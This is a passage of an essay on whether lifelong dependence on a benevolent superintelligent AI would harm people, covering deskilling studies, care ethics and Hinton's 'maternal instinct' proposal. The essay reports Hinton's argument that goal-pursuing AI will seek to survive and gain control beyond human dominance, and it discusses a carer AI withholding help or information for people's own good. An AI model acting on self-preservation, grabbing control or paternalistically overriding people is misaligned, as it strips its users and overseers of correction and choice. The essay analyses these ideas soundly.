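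The correction seems to be less widely known than the result. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still said that plants and a few decisions had helped residents live longer. Twenty deaths on two floors are too few to establish that, though it may be true. Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments by floor rather than by person, so a better nurse or a livelier group of friends on the fourth floor could have produced the same pattern. The World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents, with 51 per cent of residents missing. A smaller, similar experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, found that residents given more say felt more competent and thought better of themselves than a control group of 14. A little responsibility seems to cheer people up, at least for a while.

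What happens afterwards may matter a good deal. In 1976 Richard Schulz studied the effect of student visits on 40 people in a retirement home over two months. Some residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some were only told in advance, some got visits at random, and some got none. Those who chose or knew the times ended up healthier and happier than the others, and knowing helped about as much as choosing. The visits stopped when the study ended.

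Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years later. The people who had benefited had declined sharply, while those who had not benefited had stayed much the same. Each group had started with only about ten people, so one or two serious illnesses could have made a large difference. But Schulz and Hanusa had a plausible explanation for why their result differed from Langer and Rodin's. The students' visits came from outside and ended when the students left, whereas the Connecticut residents had been encouraged to think of themselves as capable, and they still had their plants. If that is right, a carer that gives people control and later takes it back could leave them worse off than if it had never offered it.

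The psychologist Margret Baltes mostly observed how staff normally behaved. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, recorded how 17 staff and 36 residents responded to each other while the residents got washed and dressed. Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, did the same with 6 staff and the 48 patients on their ward, for an hour on each of 11 mornings.

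Researchers found that when a woman in an institution waited for someone to put on her stockings, she got help and some attention. If she put them on herself, the staff mostly took no notice. Baltes called this habit of rewarding helplessness the dependency-support script. Baltes and Wahl (1992), in *The dependency-support script in institutions*, also found it among old people receiving care at home. *Exploring Beliefs of Nurses About Prompting Psychogeriatric Nursing Home Residents* (2022) noted that nursing-home staff still often take over tasks that residents could help with.

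Observation alone can't prove that staff made residents dependent, since the staff might have given more help to the people who needed it. But earlier experiments had shown that how much residents do for themselves depends on how others respond. Baltes later helped train staff to encourage independence, and their residents began to do more for themselves.

Baltes thought these residents had learned that waiting for help was a way to get company, though it meant doing less and less for themselves. She did not think they had given up, as people do when they learn that nothing they do makes any difference. For a resident with little strength, it might even be sensible to save her energy for visitors by letting a nurse dress her.

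### What carries over to the ship

Nobody on the ship expects Ruth to have a job, so she should be spared the shame that seems to make unemployment so painful. But if machines took some jobs years before others, people who lost theirs early would live among people who thought everyone should work, and some of them would still feel that shame. Losing a job seems to make people less unhappy where local unemployment is higher, but in Denmark plant closures raised mortality more in those places. Perhaps the men there had less hope of finding another job, which would hardly matter to Ruth.

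The findings about choice are harder to apply. Suppose Ruth's grandmother was a nurse who loved her work and was forced out when the machines took over. The evidence on forced retirement suggests that she would have had a bad time, even with plenty of money. Ruth never had a job to lose, so she is neither a voluntary nor an involuntary retiree. Nearly everything in the review concerns people who grew up expecting to work, or at least among people who did. It can help predict how the first generation would respond to the change, but it is much less useful for predicting how their grandchildren would fare.

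Retirees make up for some of what they have lost by volunteering. Studies of older adults find benefits from as little as one hour a week. But the benefits are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, and volunteers normally do things that would otherwise not get done. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young Americans conservation work during the Great Depression, added about a year to participants' lives, and the country also needed that work. No study shows whether serving soup for an hour a week would help Ruth if everybody knew that a machine served it better.

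None of these groups has lived with a carer that surpassed them in everything, either. A nursing-home resident may be a better cook than the aide who brings her lunch, and can give the aide advice about her marriage. A financially dependent wife often knows far more than her husband about raising their children. Small children come closest, because their parents are better than they are at almost everything. But children expect to catch up, and much of what they do all day is practice for it.

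But much of the harm that dependent people suffer today comes from unreliable or selfish providers, such as husbands who leave or governments that cut subsidies when oil prices fall. A benevolent AI would not abandon Ruth or cut her allowance to punish her for complaining, so the divorce figures and the history of the Gulf subsidies are weak evidence of how she would fare under it.

Baltes's finding is harder to dismiss, because the staff she watched encouraged dependence by helping people who were struggling, without needing to be unkind or unreliable. A superintelligent carer would have time to let an old man do up his own buttons, unlike a nurse with eight patients to dress before breakfast. But it would also notice every struggle sooner than a nurse could, and if it always responded by helping, Ruth would learn to wait for help.

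## Would people lose their abilities, and can AI help without causing that?

If Ruth gets used to waiting for help, she will have less to teach her daughter, who will then have less to teach anyone else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a whole civilisation could lose its abilities this way. This could happen even if nobody forgot anything, because children would no longer have a reason to learn.

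Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that civilisation has lasted only because each generation learned it from the one before. Books store knowledge, but people have to read them before they can use it. He estimates that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived spent about a trillion years in total on teaching and learning, or roughly ten years each. Machines change this because they can use knowledge as well as store it. Civilisation could then keep running even if nobody in it understood how, and people would lose the practical reason to spend years learning. Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse. He compares humanity's situation to life on a cruise ship whose voyage never ends, an explicit reference to *WALL-E*.

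Writers on AI risk use the term "enfeeblement" for the loss of human knowledge, skill and initiative that results when machines do the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as a systemic risk, meaning it could happen without any single AI behaving badly.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell added that scientific curiosity does not come naturally. Children who survive alone in the wild don't grow up to write poetry, study physics or even speak. He thinks societies reward learning, with everything from school grades to Nobel prizes, mostly because they need competent people. If that need ended, the rewards might decay very quickly.

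He may underrate how much people learn for fun. Ruth is learning a Schubert sonata that the ship could play for her. But few people would study drainage or the safe dose of an anaesthetic for fun, and a civilisation without machines would need that knowledge more than music. He may also overrate how much practical reasons matter to children. Most children learn fractions because adults insist, without ever seeing the point. Schools might therefore last for a generation or two after people stopped needing them, until adults no longer saw the point either.

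A craft can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose 1,000 passengers know how to repair the ship's engines. Each year 3 per cent of them die or retire, and new apprentices replace only a third of those, so the total shrinks by 2 per cent a year. The passengers would hardly notice the loss of 20 people in the first year. But after 50 years only about 364 remain (1,000 × 0.98^50), after a century 133, and after two centuries 18. The last one is gone after about 340 years, less than halfway through the cruise in the film.

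The 2 per cent is invented, and a real craft would not shrink so smoothly. A few dozen enthusiasts might keep it going indefinitely, or it might collapse early because the remaining teachers were too scattered to run a school. The ship also differs from past societies that lost a craft, because its machines could still teach engine repair to anyone who asked. The loss would become permanent only if nobody asked, or if the machines stopped working.

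### Why it would matter

Losing these abilities would be dangerous if the AI's care failed, as the machine's does in "The Machine Stops". But safety doesn't require everyone to be capable. If the machines broke down, the passengers would need some people who could grow food, set bones and steer the ship, and it would hardly matter that Ruth was not one of them. The ship could pay a few hundred volunteers to learn these skills and practise them every month with the machines switched off. It would also need equipment simple enough for people to run, because even an engineer with twenty years' training might be unable to repair something a superintelligence designed. A benevolent AI that took its own possible failure seriously would arrange all this itself.

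Russell describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone does what suits them and everyone ends up worse off. It may seem pointless for any one person to spend years learning what machines already know, but if everybody thinks so, humanity loses its autonomy. This description fits well when the loss of a skill endangers everyone. If Ruth, a passenger on a ship steered by AI, learned to steer, everyone aboard would be a little safer, but only she would give up years to learn, so too few people would volunteer unless the others rewarded them. The description fits less well if losing an ability is bad mainly for the person who loses it. Ruth would then suffer from her own idleness, as she would if she never exercised, and the volunteers' knowledge of navigation would not help her.

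Russell thinks the loss would be bad even if the machines never failed. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a future in which most people have lost their purpose and have very little autonomy, awareness or knowledge. He called this a disaster, like nuclear war or the ruin of the biosphere.

But people have given up many skills without much regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, mentions sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They can still go wherever they want. The study counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. By this standard, Ruth could safely forget long division, but not how to tell a good argument from a bad one, because she would then have to take everything the ship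 told her on trust.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. He agrees that people would lose knowledge and autonomy, but he worries more that they would lose the capacity to care about anything. By care he means being involved with people and projects so that how they turn out matters to you, rather than feeling affection. He thinks this takes four skills, each of which needs practice.

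Suppose Ruth's friend has stopped making jokes. She has to notice this and let it trouble her, which Rousse calls receptivity. She then has to work out what is troubling her and put it into words. If she decides to stand by him, she commits herself without knowing how it will end. Finally, she has to make promises to him and to their other friends, keep them, and apologise when she doesn't. The ship could take over all of this. It could tell her that his mood has changed, write her a kind message to send, predict how long he will be unhappy, and put her visits in the diary. Her friend might be looked after just as well, but Ruth would get no practice at caring for him.

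Putting things into words matters for more than friendship. Rousse mentions the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise something that kept happening to them at work and organise against it. If the ship's AI worded every complaint on board, the passengers might never come up with one it had missed.

If Rousse is right, people could become enfeebled without minding. A passenger who can't repair an engine can still wish she could, but one who has stopped caring won't mind that she has stopped. Her contentment would then be even weaker evidence that she lives well. But Rousse offers no evidence that the capacity to care weakens without use. He compares receptivity to falling in love, which people seem to manage without practice. He also admits that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartel members care about their business. People who cared deeply could still live badly or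 make life worse for everyone else.

### What happens to skills when AI helps

The best evidence on whether people lose skills comes from studies of how they perform when they have to work without AI again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill through disuse. It notes that each decision to let AI do something may be reasonable, even though these decisions together erode the skill.

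The most discussed case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, such as adenomas. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such a system. The study covered only examinations done without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

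If AI caused this, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. *Brainrot* (2026), which warns of deskilling and addiction, attributes the drop to AI. But the study only compared two periods, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists more objections from the published debate. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had got worse at spotting them.

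A newer study found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
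| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the final examinations, which raised the average. So the doctors apparently neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it. The study is too small to settle this, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent. Those doctors also did no better while the AI was on, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

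Studies of learners find harm more often. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 chatbot that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone. People who had been given the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The chatbot group also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

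That comparison was biased against the chatbot. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. So they ran a second experiment in which everyone took a short test before anyone could use the chatbot. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

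How people used the chatbot also mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems by themselves. Another 27 per cent had asked for hints or explanations, and they solved 76 per cent, about as many as the people who never had a chatbot. They chose to ask for hints, so they may already have been keener to learn, though they had done about as well as the others on the test beforehand.

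Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, which is far too short to show what years of help would do, and most of the harm may just have been missed practice. But other studies have found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, in which teenagers practised maths with GPT-4, a much older model. Those who had used it as a plain chatbot later did worse without it, while a version that worked as a tutor did less harm. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 people new to software engineering. Those who had AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively. It also didn't save them much time.

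People can easily miss such a gap because work done with AI looks good. *Brainrot* also reports a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants tried data-science tasks, and those with AI did better. An employer can't tell from such a result what the consultants could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker players may have asked more. But those who asked also scored higher with AI than they later did alone. The ship's passengers could likewise look very capable while the machines were running.

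The evidence that experts lose what they already know is thin, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. The evidence that people learn less when they are given the answers is stronger. The findings about learners matter more for life on the ship, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on experts forgetting anything and Ruth's daughter, who is five, has few skills to lose.

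Very little research addresses Rousse's worry about care, but Anthropic's study comes close. In it, Sharma and colleagues used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, while keeping users' words private, for ones that might leave someone with false beliefs or in which someone handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were riskier than technical ones.

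One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over a hundred or more exchanges. Claude also chose the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. The users mostly sent what it wrote and came back for the next message. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Rousse would say that finding the words is part of caring, and that they had let a machine do it. But the study can't show that anyone became worse at writing romantic messages, because nobody knows how well these people wrote them before.

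### AI that holds back

If people learn less when they get answers, a benevolent AI could give fewer answers. Russell gives the example of parents who could keep tying a small child's shoelaces but one day stop so that the child will learn. He told 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes tell people to tie their own laces too.

An adult might understandably find this patronising. A child whose parents won't tie her laces will learn to tie them herself in a few weeks, and in a few years she will leave home. Ruth is already grown up, and the ship will be cleverer than her for as long as she lives. She may also have good reasons not to want to learn something, since studying navigation would take time away from the piano.

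Russell asks in his book whether far superior machines will treat humanity like a child for ever. He suspects not, partly because people could switch the machines off, while children can't do that to their parents. Having that power protects Ruth's dignity, but it makes the ship's refusals to help less effective, because she will overrule them whenever she is tired, and so will everybody else. Without it, the ship decides what she has to be good at. Russell expects that machines might say no and that lazy, short-sighted people would disagree with them.

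He therefore looks for the solution in culture rather than in engineering. He wants a movement that would teach people to value autonomy and ability above self-indulgence, and he compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. Such a movement would have to reshape people's preferences all over the world, perhaps with the help of superintelligent machines. That seems more intrusive than refusing to tie someone's shoes, because when the ship refuses Ruth a favour, it doesn't change what she wants.

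Brian Christian, a writer on AI who also worked on the fraction experiments, discusses when a carer may refuse. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, retells Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), about a house that does everything for a family. When the father proposes switching it off for a while, one of the children is appalled at the thought of having to tie their own shoes. The father has already removed a machine that painted pictures, because he wanted his son to learn to paint. The boy replies that he doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell. Christian suggests several possible grounds for refusing people what they want:

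- The carer has wishes of its own, as parents do when they keep a child away from an electric socket.
- The person will be grateful later.
- The person's own aims conflict, and the carer serves the higher one.
- The carer knows what is good for the person, whatever they happen to want.

It is reasonable to let a child struggle with her laces because she will be grateful later. Later gratitude is a poor guide for a superintelligence, which could bring people up to be grateful for almost anything. If the ship claims to know what is good for Ruth regardless of what she wants, it may be right, but it is being patronising. Its own preference for capable passengers wouldn't satisfy her as a reason either.

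Appealing to Ruth's own higher aims is much easier to defend, because she can state them herself. In January, she could tell the ship to give her only hints about the sonata until spring, even if she begs for more in March. If it then refuses her, it is following her own rule, so she might be annoyed but could hardly call it patronising. A rule like this would probably help a lot of people, since most of those in the fraction experiment took the answers when nothing stopped them, but it wouldn't help a passenger who never wanted to learn anything.

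Children can't make such rules for themselves, and adults already decide what children have to learn. Ruth could ask the ship to let her daughter struggle with her laces and her fractions, as a good teacher would, and to leave the choice to her when she grows up. If enough parents did this, each generation would learn the basics, and those who wanted to go further could. This would not produce many drainage engineers, but the ship could pay for those.

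*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that chatbots which withhold answers or reply with questions can keep people from doing worse later, but have not yet left them better off than people who practise without AI. Other kinds of teaching may be easier to beat. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. A superintelligence would surely teach better than any of these systems, so we can infer little from their limits about the ship, where getting Ruth to want the lesson may be harder than teaching it.

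Withholding AI help can also hurt people who never agreed to go without it. Hospitals could keep doctors in practice by switching off the AI for some examinations, but the less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in about eight more patients out of every hundred when it was on. Switching it off would mean missing some patients' polyps. On the ship, trainee surgeons could practise on simulations, and the machines could step in before anyone came to harm. The trainees would learn most of what a surgeon knows, but no patient would ever need them.

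Rousse thinks designers should worry less about separate skills and ask four questions about any AI system:

1. Does it widen or narrow what people notice and let themselves be moved by?
2. Does it help them find their own words or supply the words for them?
3. Does it make clear what they would be committing themselves to, or turn the decision into a recommendation?
4. Does it strengthen the ways people make promises, hold each other to them and repair mistakes, or bypass them?

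Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her friend. A ship that wrote and delivered a perfect apology for her would fail at least the tests about words and about repairing mistakes. A ship that asked her what she was sorry for, then left her to knock on his door, would do much better. This would take little restraint, and Ruth might not even feel that the ship was holding back.

The tests are harder to apply when help and interference look alike. Someone who has had a stroke may need the ship to find words for her, and that wouldn't make her care any less about her friends. Rousse also wants AI to leave people some uncertainty, so that they can still commit themselves to things. If the ship can predict that Ruth's marriage will fail, it could keep quiet unless she asks. But if she asks and it refuses to tell her, to protect her ability to commit, it is withholding the prediction for her own good,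 much as AUTO withheld information from its passengers. It would be better for the ship to warn her what kind of answer she might get and let her decide whether to hear it.

AI companies have begun to write rules about this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says it can be fine for people to rely on Claude for things like code they can't write themselves, but that it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is close to the rule Ruth made in January, except that Claude usually has to guess what the person would say.

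Written rules only partly shape a chatbot, however. Sharma and colleagues explain that companies still train their models largely on human ratings, which mostly record what people liked at the time. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them. Even a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one. Perhaps people often want to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings are accurate and refusing them would be patronising. But a company that depends on pleasing its customers will find it hard to learn which of them would have been glad of a refusal. A benevolent superintelligence would not have to please anyone to stay in business, so it could refuse people even if that made it less popular.

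Christian asks for more than any of these rules. He writes that true care must empower people to look after each other and "to no longer need care", and he borrows the poet Kahlil Gibran's image of parents as bows and their children as arrows. He makes an exception for people who are dying, because no carer can make them independent, though a good one can still prepare them for what is coming. The passengers are healthy and may live for centuries, and the ship could teach them a great deal, but none of them will ever be able to look after herself as well as it can, so they fit neither case.

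## Is dependence on a carer bad in itself?

If needing others is shameful, everyone should be ashamed, including people who would find it humiliating to need the ship for the rest of their lives, even if it was kind to them and they kept every skill they had. The visitor who pities Ruth spent his first years in nappies and may spend his last ones in a nursing home. In between, he eats food that strangers grow, and he would be in trouble within days if other strangers stopped running the power stations.

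### Why needing care is nothing to be ashamed of

In American politics, "dependent" is an insult. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay recalls in *Dependency* that Mitt Romney called 47 per cent of the population dependent, and that the remark caused enough offence to hurt him in the 2012 presidential election.

Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe disabilities and has needed care all her life. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that theories of justice start with the wrong sort of person, an independent adult who bargains with other independent adults. University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls* quotes her as calling this person a "fictive creation" of men privileged enough to leave dependence for others to deal with. She pointed out that everyone is some mother's child. Somebody put years of work into each of us before we could do anything useful in return, so a person's worth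 can't depend on being independent. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2020) describes people without disabilities as only "temporarily abled".

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that moral philosophers had been making a similar mistake since Plato. Patheos' *MacIntyre’s Revelatory Argument About Disability* quotes his complaint that ill and disabled people appear in their books almost entirely as objects of benevolence, while the people helping them are always "rational, healthy, and untroubled". In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argued that to flourish, people need both the virtues that let them reason and answer for themselves and what he called the virtues of acknowledged dependence. These include accepting help without resentment and giving it to people who can't repay it.

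MacIntyre thought people learn both in networks of giving and receiving, which Bernacchio (2018) describes as relationships without calculation that help people cope with vulnerability. A woman whose parents nursed her through an illness may never nurse them, but she may sit up with a neighbour's sick child thirty years later. But in a passage collected on the website For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre warns that such networks usually also express hierarchies of power, which often stop people from getting what is good for them.

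If Kittay and MacIntyre are right, *WALL-E* is a poor guide to what is wrong with dependence. The film uses fat bodies in motorised chairs to depict decline, and the captain struggles to his feet when he recovers his courage. The journalist Daniel Engber complained in Slate in 2008 that it equated obesity with environmental collapse. The director, Andrew Stanton, said he had meant the passengers to look like big babies. A woman who drives a powered chair to work might still wonder why the film uses one to show that somebody has given up. When John falls out of his chair and can't get up, it is shocking that the other passengers drive past him, not that he needs help. Disability scholars have long warned against treating need itself as degrading, partly because doing so may lead people to conclude that a life like Sesha's is not worth living.

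The disabled activists who founded a Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California, in 1972 used "independence" to mean deciding what help they got, when, and from whom, even if they could do very little unaided. By this standard, a man who needs an assistant to dress him is independent if he chooses his clothes and can hire someone else when the assistant is rude.

Some disability scholars are less comfortable with dependence than Kittay is. *Four paradigm cases of dependency in care relations* contrasts her talk of "needed dependencies" with that of Anita Silvers, a philosopher who lived with the effects of childhood polio and wrote of people being "consigned to the position of dependence". Silvers feared that replacing the ideal of equality with an ethics of care would produce an even more oppressive paternalism. If someone in a wheelchair needs strangers to carry her up a staircase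 only because the architect didn't put in a ramp, the right response to her dependence is to build one. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) also objects that Kittay leaves too much of care a private matter between dependants and their carers, and proposes to start from the disabled person's standing as a citizen.

### Acting with help

The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka took the idea of citizenship much further in *Zoopolis* (2011), arguing that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens. Some defenders of animal rights consider the dependence of pets and farm animals so undignified that they would rather let these species die out. Donaldson and Kymlicka replied that the indignity lies largely in how people view dependence. Someone who despises it sees grovelling when a dog nudges his empty bowl, but others can see an animal who knows what he wants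 and how to get it.

Donaldson and Kymlicka called this dependent agency, an idea they borrowed from work on people with severe cognitive disabilities. A man who can't speak may still prefer one carer to another and hate the swimming pool. An assistant who knows him well can read this in his face and act on it. For this to work, the assistant has to offer him real choices, watch how he responds, and let his responses change what happens next. Donaldson and Kymlicka thought such responses should influence the rules everyone lives by, as well as daily choices such as what to eat.

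Ruth has a great advantage over the dog because she can tell the ship that she hates the swimming pool, however much cleverer it is. Depending on the ship doesn't rule out agency, provided that her wishes make a difference to what it does. The danger is that the ship might interpret her too freely. If an assistant misreads a silent man, his sister can correct the assistant because she also knows him. If the ship announced that Ruth had asked for a farm but really wanted reassurance, it would be harder to correct, because it would know far more psychology than anyone who disagreed and might sometimes be right. A good carer would need a strong habit of taking people at their word.

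### What would be new

Even so, none of these writers was thinking of a carer like the ship. Its passengers would depend on it permanently for everything practical and have nothing to offer that it needed. Every human being would be in the same position. People often compare life under benevolent AI to more familiar kinds of care, none of which shares all four features.

| Who receives care? | For everything? | For good? | One-way? | Everybody at once? |
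|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | At first | No | Mostly, though parents may need help later | No |
| Patient | Sometimes | Usually not | During treatment | No |
| Pet | Nearly | Yes | No, owners want company | Whole breeds, but not all animals |
| Pensioner | Mostly for money | Yes | Now, but often after years of paying in | No |
| Citizen | For law, safety and much else | Yes | No, states need taxes and workers | Yes, but citizens depend on each other |
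| Passenger | For everything practical | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes |

Depending on one carer for everything is mainly a problem if the carer fails. The visitor depends on thousands of suppliers, who are unlikely to all fail him at once, and he can change his grocer. A patient in intensive care may depend on one team for every breath, but nobody thinks less of her for it. Ruth is also less dependent than she looks. Kittay (1995) distinguished people who need help only in certain areas from those who are "utterly dependent", and Ruth can still dress herself, win an argument and comfort her friend.

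The permanence of Ruth's dependence is harder to assess. Sesha's life shows that someone can need care for good without losing any worth. But Sesha needs care because of her condition, while Ruth needs it because machines have taken over work that people used to do for each other. In this respect, Ruth's dependence is more like that of the woman at the bottom of the stairs. Kittay accepted that cultural practices can make dependence worse, and her argument for respecting unavoidable dependence doesn't justify creating more of it.

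People have been making themselves more dependent on others for centuries, often with good reason. In 1900, a child with type 1 diabetes died because there was no insulin treatment. Today a diabetic depends on a factory every day of her life and would be foolish to resent it. New dependence may be worth accepting for the benefits that come with it. Any harm then has to come from something more specific than dependence itself, such as losing abilities or the power to refuse.

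Ruth can't repay the ship, but that is no reason to be ashamed. Gopnik (2023) argues in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* that care doesn't work like a contract. A husband who looks after a wife with Alzheimer's isn't trading anything, and such relationships strike us as especially loving because they are so unequal. A pensioner can at least feel that she has paid in, as could Ruth's grandmother, who worked as a nurse until the machines replaced her. Ruth lives on other people's contributions, as do all babies and many heirs.

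In the network MacIntyre described, people who have received help pass it on to others who need it, but she would rarely get the chance because the ship would usually reach those others first. People seem to want to help from a very early age. Christian describes experiments in which eighteen-month-olds saw an adult reaching for something or trying to open a door with full hands, and went to help without being asked. He suggests that helping others is one of the few human needs that the machines in Forster's and Bradbury's stories cannot meet. In Forster's story, Kuno asks his mother to visit him in person, but she has had so little practice at supporting anyone that she can hardly help him.

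Gopnik thinks we love people because we care for them, more than we care for them because we love them. Fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults who actively look after a baby show bodily changes similar to those of mothers, and these changes seem to affect whether they keep looking after it. If she is right, a robot that took every night feed could leave a parent less attached to the child, even if the child was well fed. The ship would then do better to bring Ruth the bottle and let her feed the baby herself.

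Everyone's dependence on the ship may matter more than any of this. People who need care today usually know others who don't currently need it and can speak up for them. Sesha has her mother, and nursing home residents have inspectors and daughters who notice bruises. On the ship, everybody who might complain on Ruth's behalf would depend on the same carer, and nobody would have seen a different one. Kittay's idea of equality would also apply only in part. A nurse has a reason to see her patient as an equal because she was once a baby and may one day be a patient herself, but an AI has never been a baby. Universal dependence does have one clear benefit, since nobody could use "dependent" as an insult against one group of passengers.

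The pet is the closest match to the passenger in the table, and the comparison is unpleasant. People have bred pugs to please their owners, with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, and an AI could likewise shape people to suit its idea of a good passenger. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has compared people under a benevolent AI to pets because their freedom would depend on the AI's goodwill. Unlike her dog, though, Ruth can discuss how the ship is run.

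Citizenship is a better model to aim for, because citizens can depend on a state all their lives and still have a say in it. The ship could give its passengers every right a citizen has, but it couldn't make itself need them the way a state needs taxpayers, and nobody knows how much the rights would be worth without that need.

### The AI as mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks humanity should accept the position of the child. He proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that companies give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

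1. Any intelligent AI that pursues goals will soon also try to stay alive and to get more control.
2. People will not be able to dominate an AI that is much cleverer than they are.
3. They will therefore be safe only if the AI cares about them.
4. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".
5. Most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die.

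To illustrate the second step, Hinton said AI could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He admitted he didn't know how to build an AI with maternal instincts (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*).

He has kept to the idea since. In August 2026 he told reporters that people might still manage to make AI care about them more than about itself "because we're still in control" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, CNN, 2026). At a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he said that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to get rid of the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) quotes him, in Spanish, as saying that we should think of AIs as our mothers and not as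 our ridiculous assistants.

Hinton offers this as a plan for survival, and it may be a good one. It is less attractive as a plan for how to live, because a baby controls very little. It can bring its mother to the cot by crying, but she decides whether it gets milk, medicine or a nap. Ruth would presumably want more control over her life than just being able to get the ship's attention.

Boran (2026), who criticises the proposal in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton's explanation of why he prefers mothers to assistants: "an assistant is someone you can fire", but you can't fire your mother. The activists in Berkeley wanted assistants because they could fire them. Many of them were tired of being mothered, and being able to fire a carer was part of what they meant by independence. Hinton could reply that nobody will be able to fire a superintelligence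 anyway, so people should build one they would never want to fire.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his proposal to make AI like a mother to people was "the wrong way to frame it". ABC17 News reports that she called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she described AI as a tool at the same conference a year later. If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to be their mother. But an AI that runs everything is no longer a tool in human hands, so Li is rejecting the scenario rather than explaining how to live in it.

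She also treats dignity and agency as a pair, but Kittay's work suggests that someone can have dignity with little agency. A newborn baby has hardly any agency, but nobody thinks it lacks dignity. As the ship's baby, Ruth would keep her dignity but might lose her agency.

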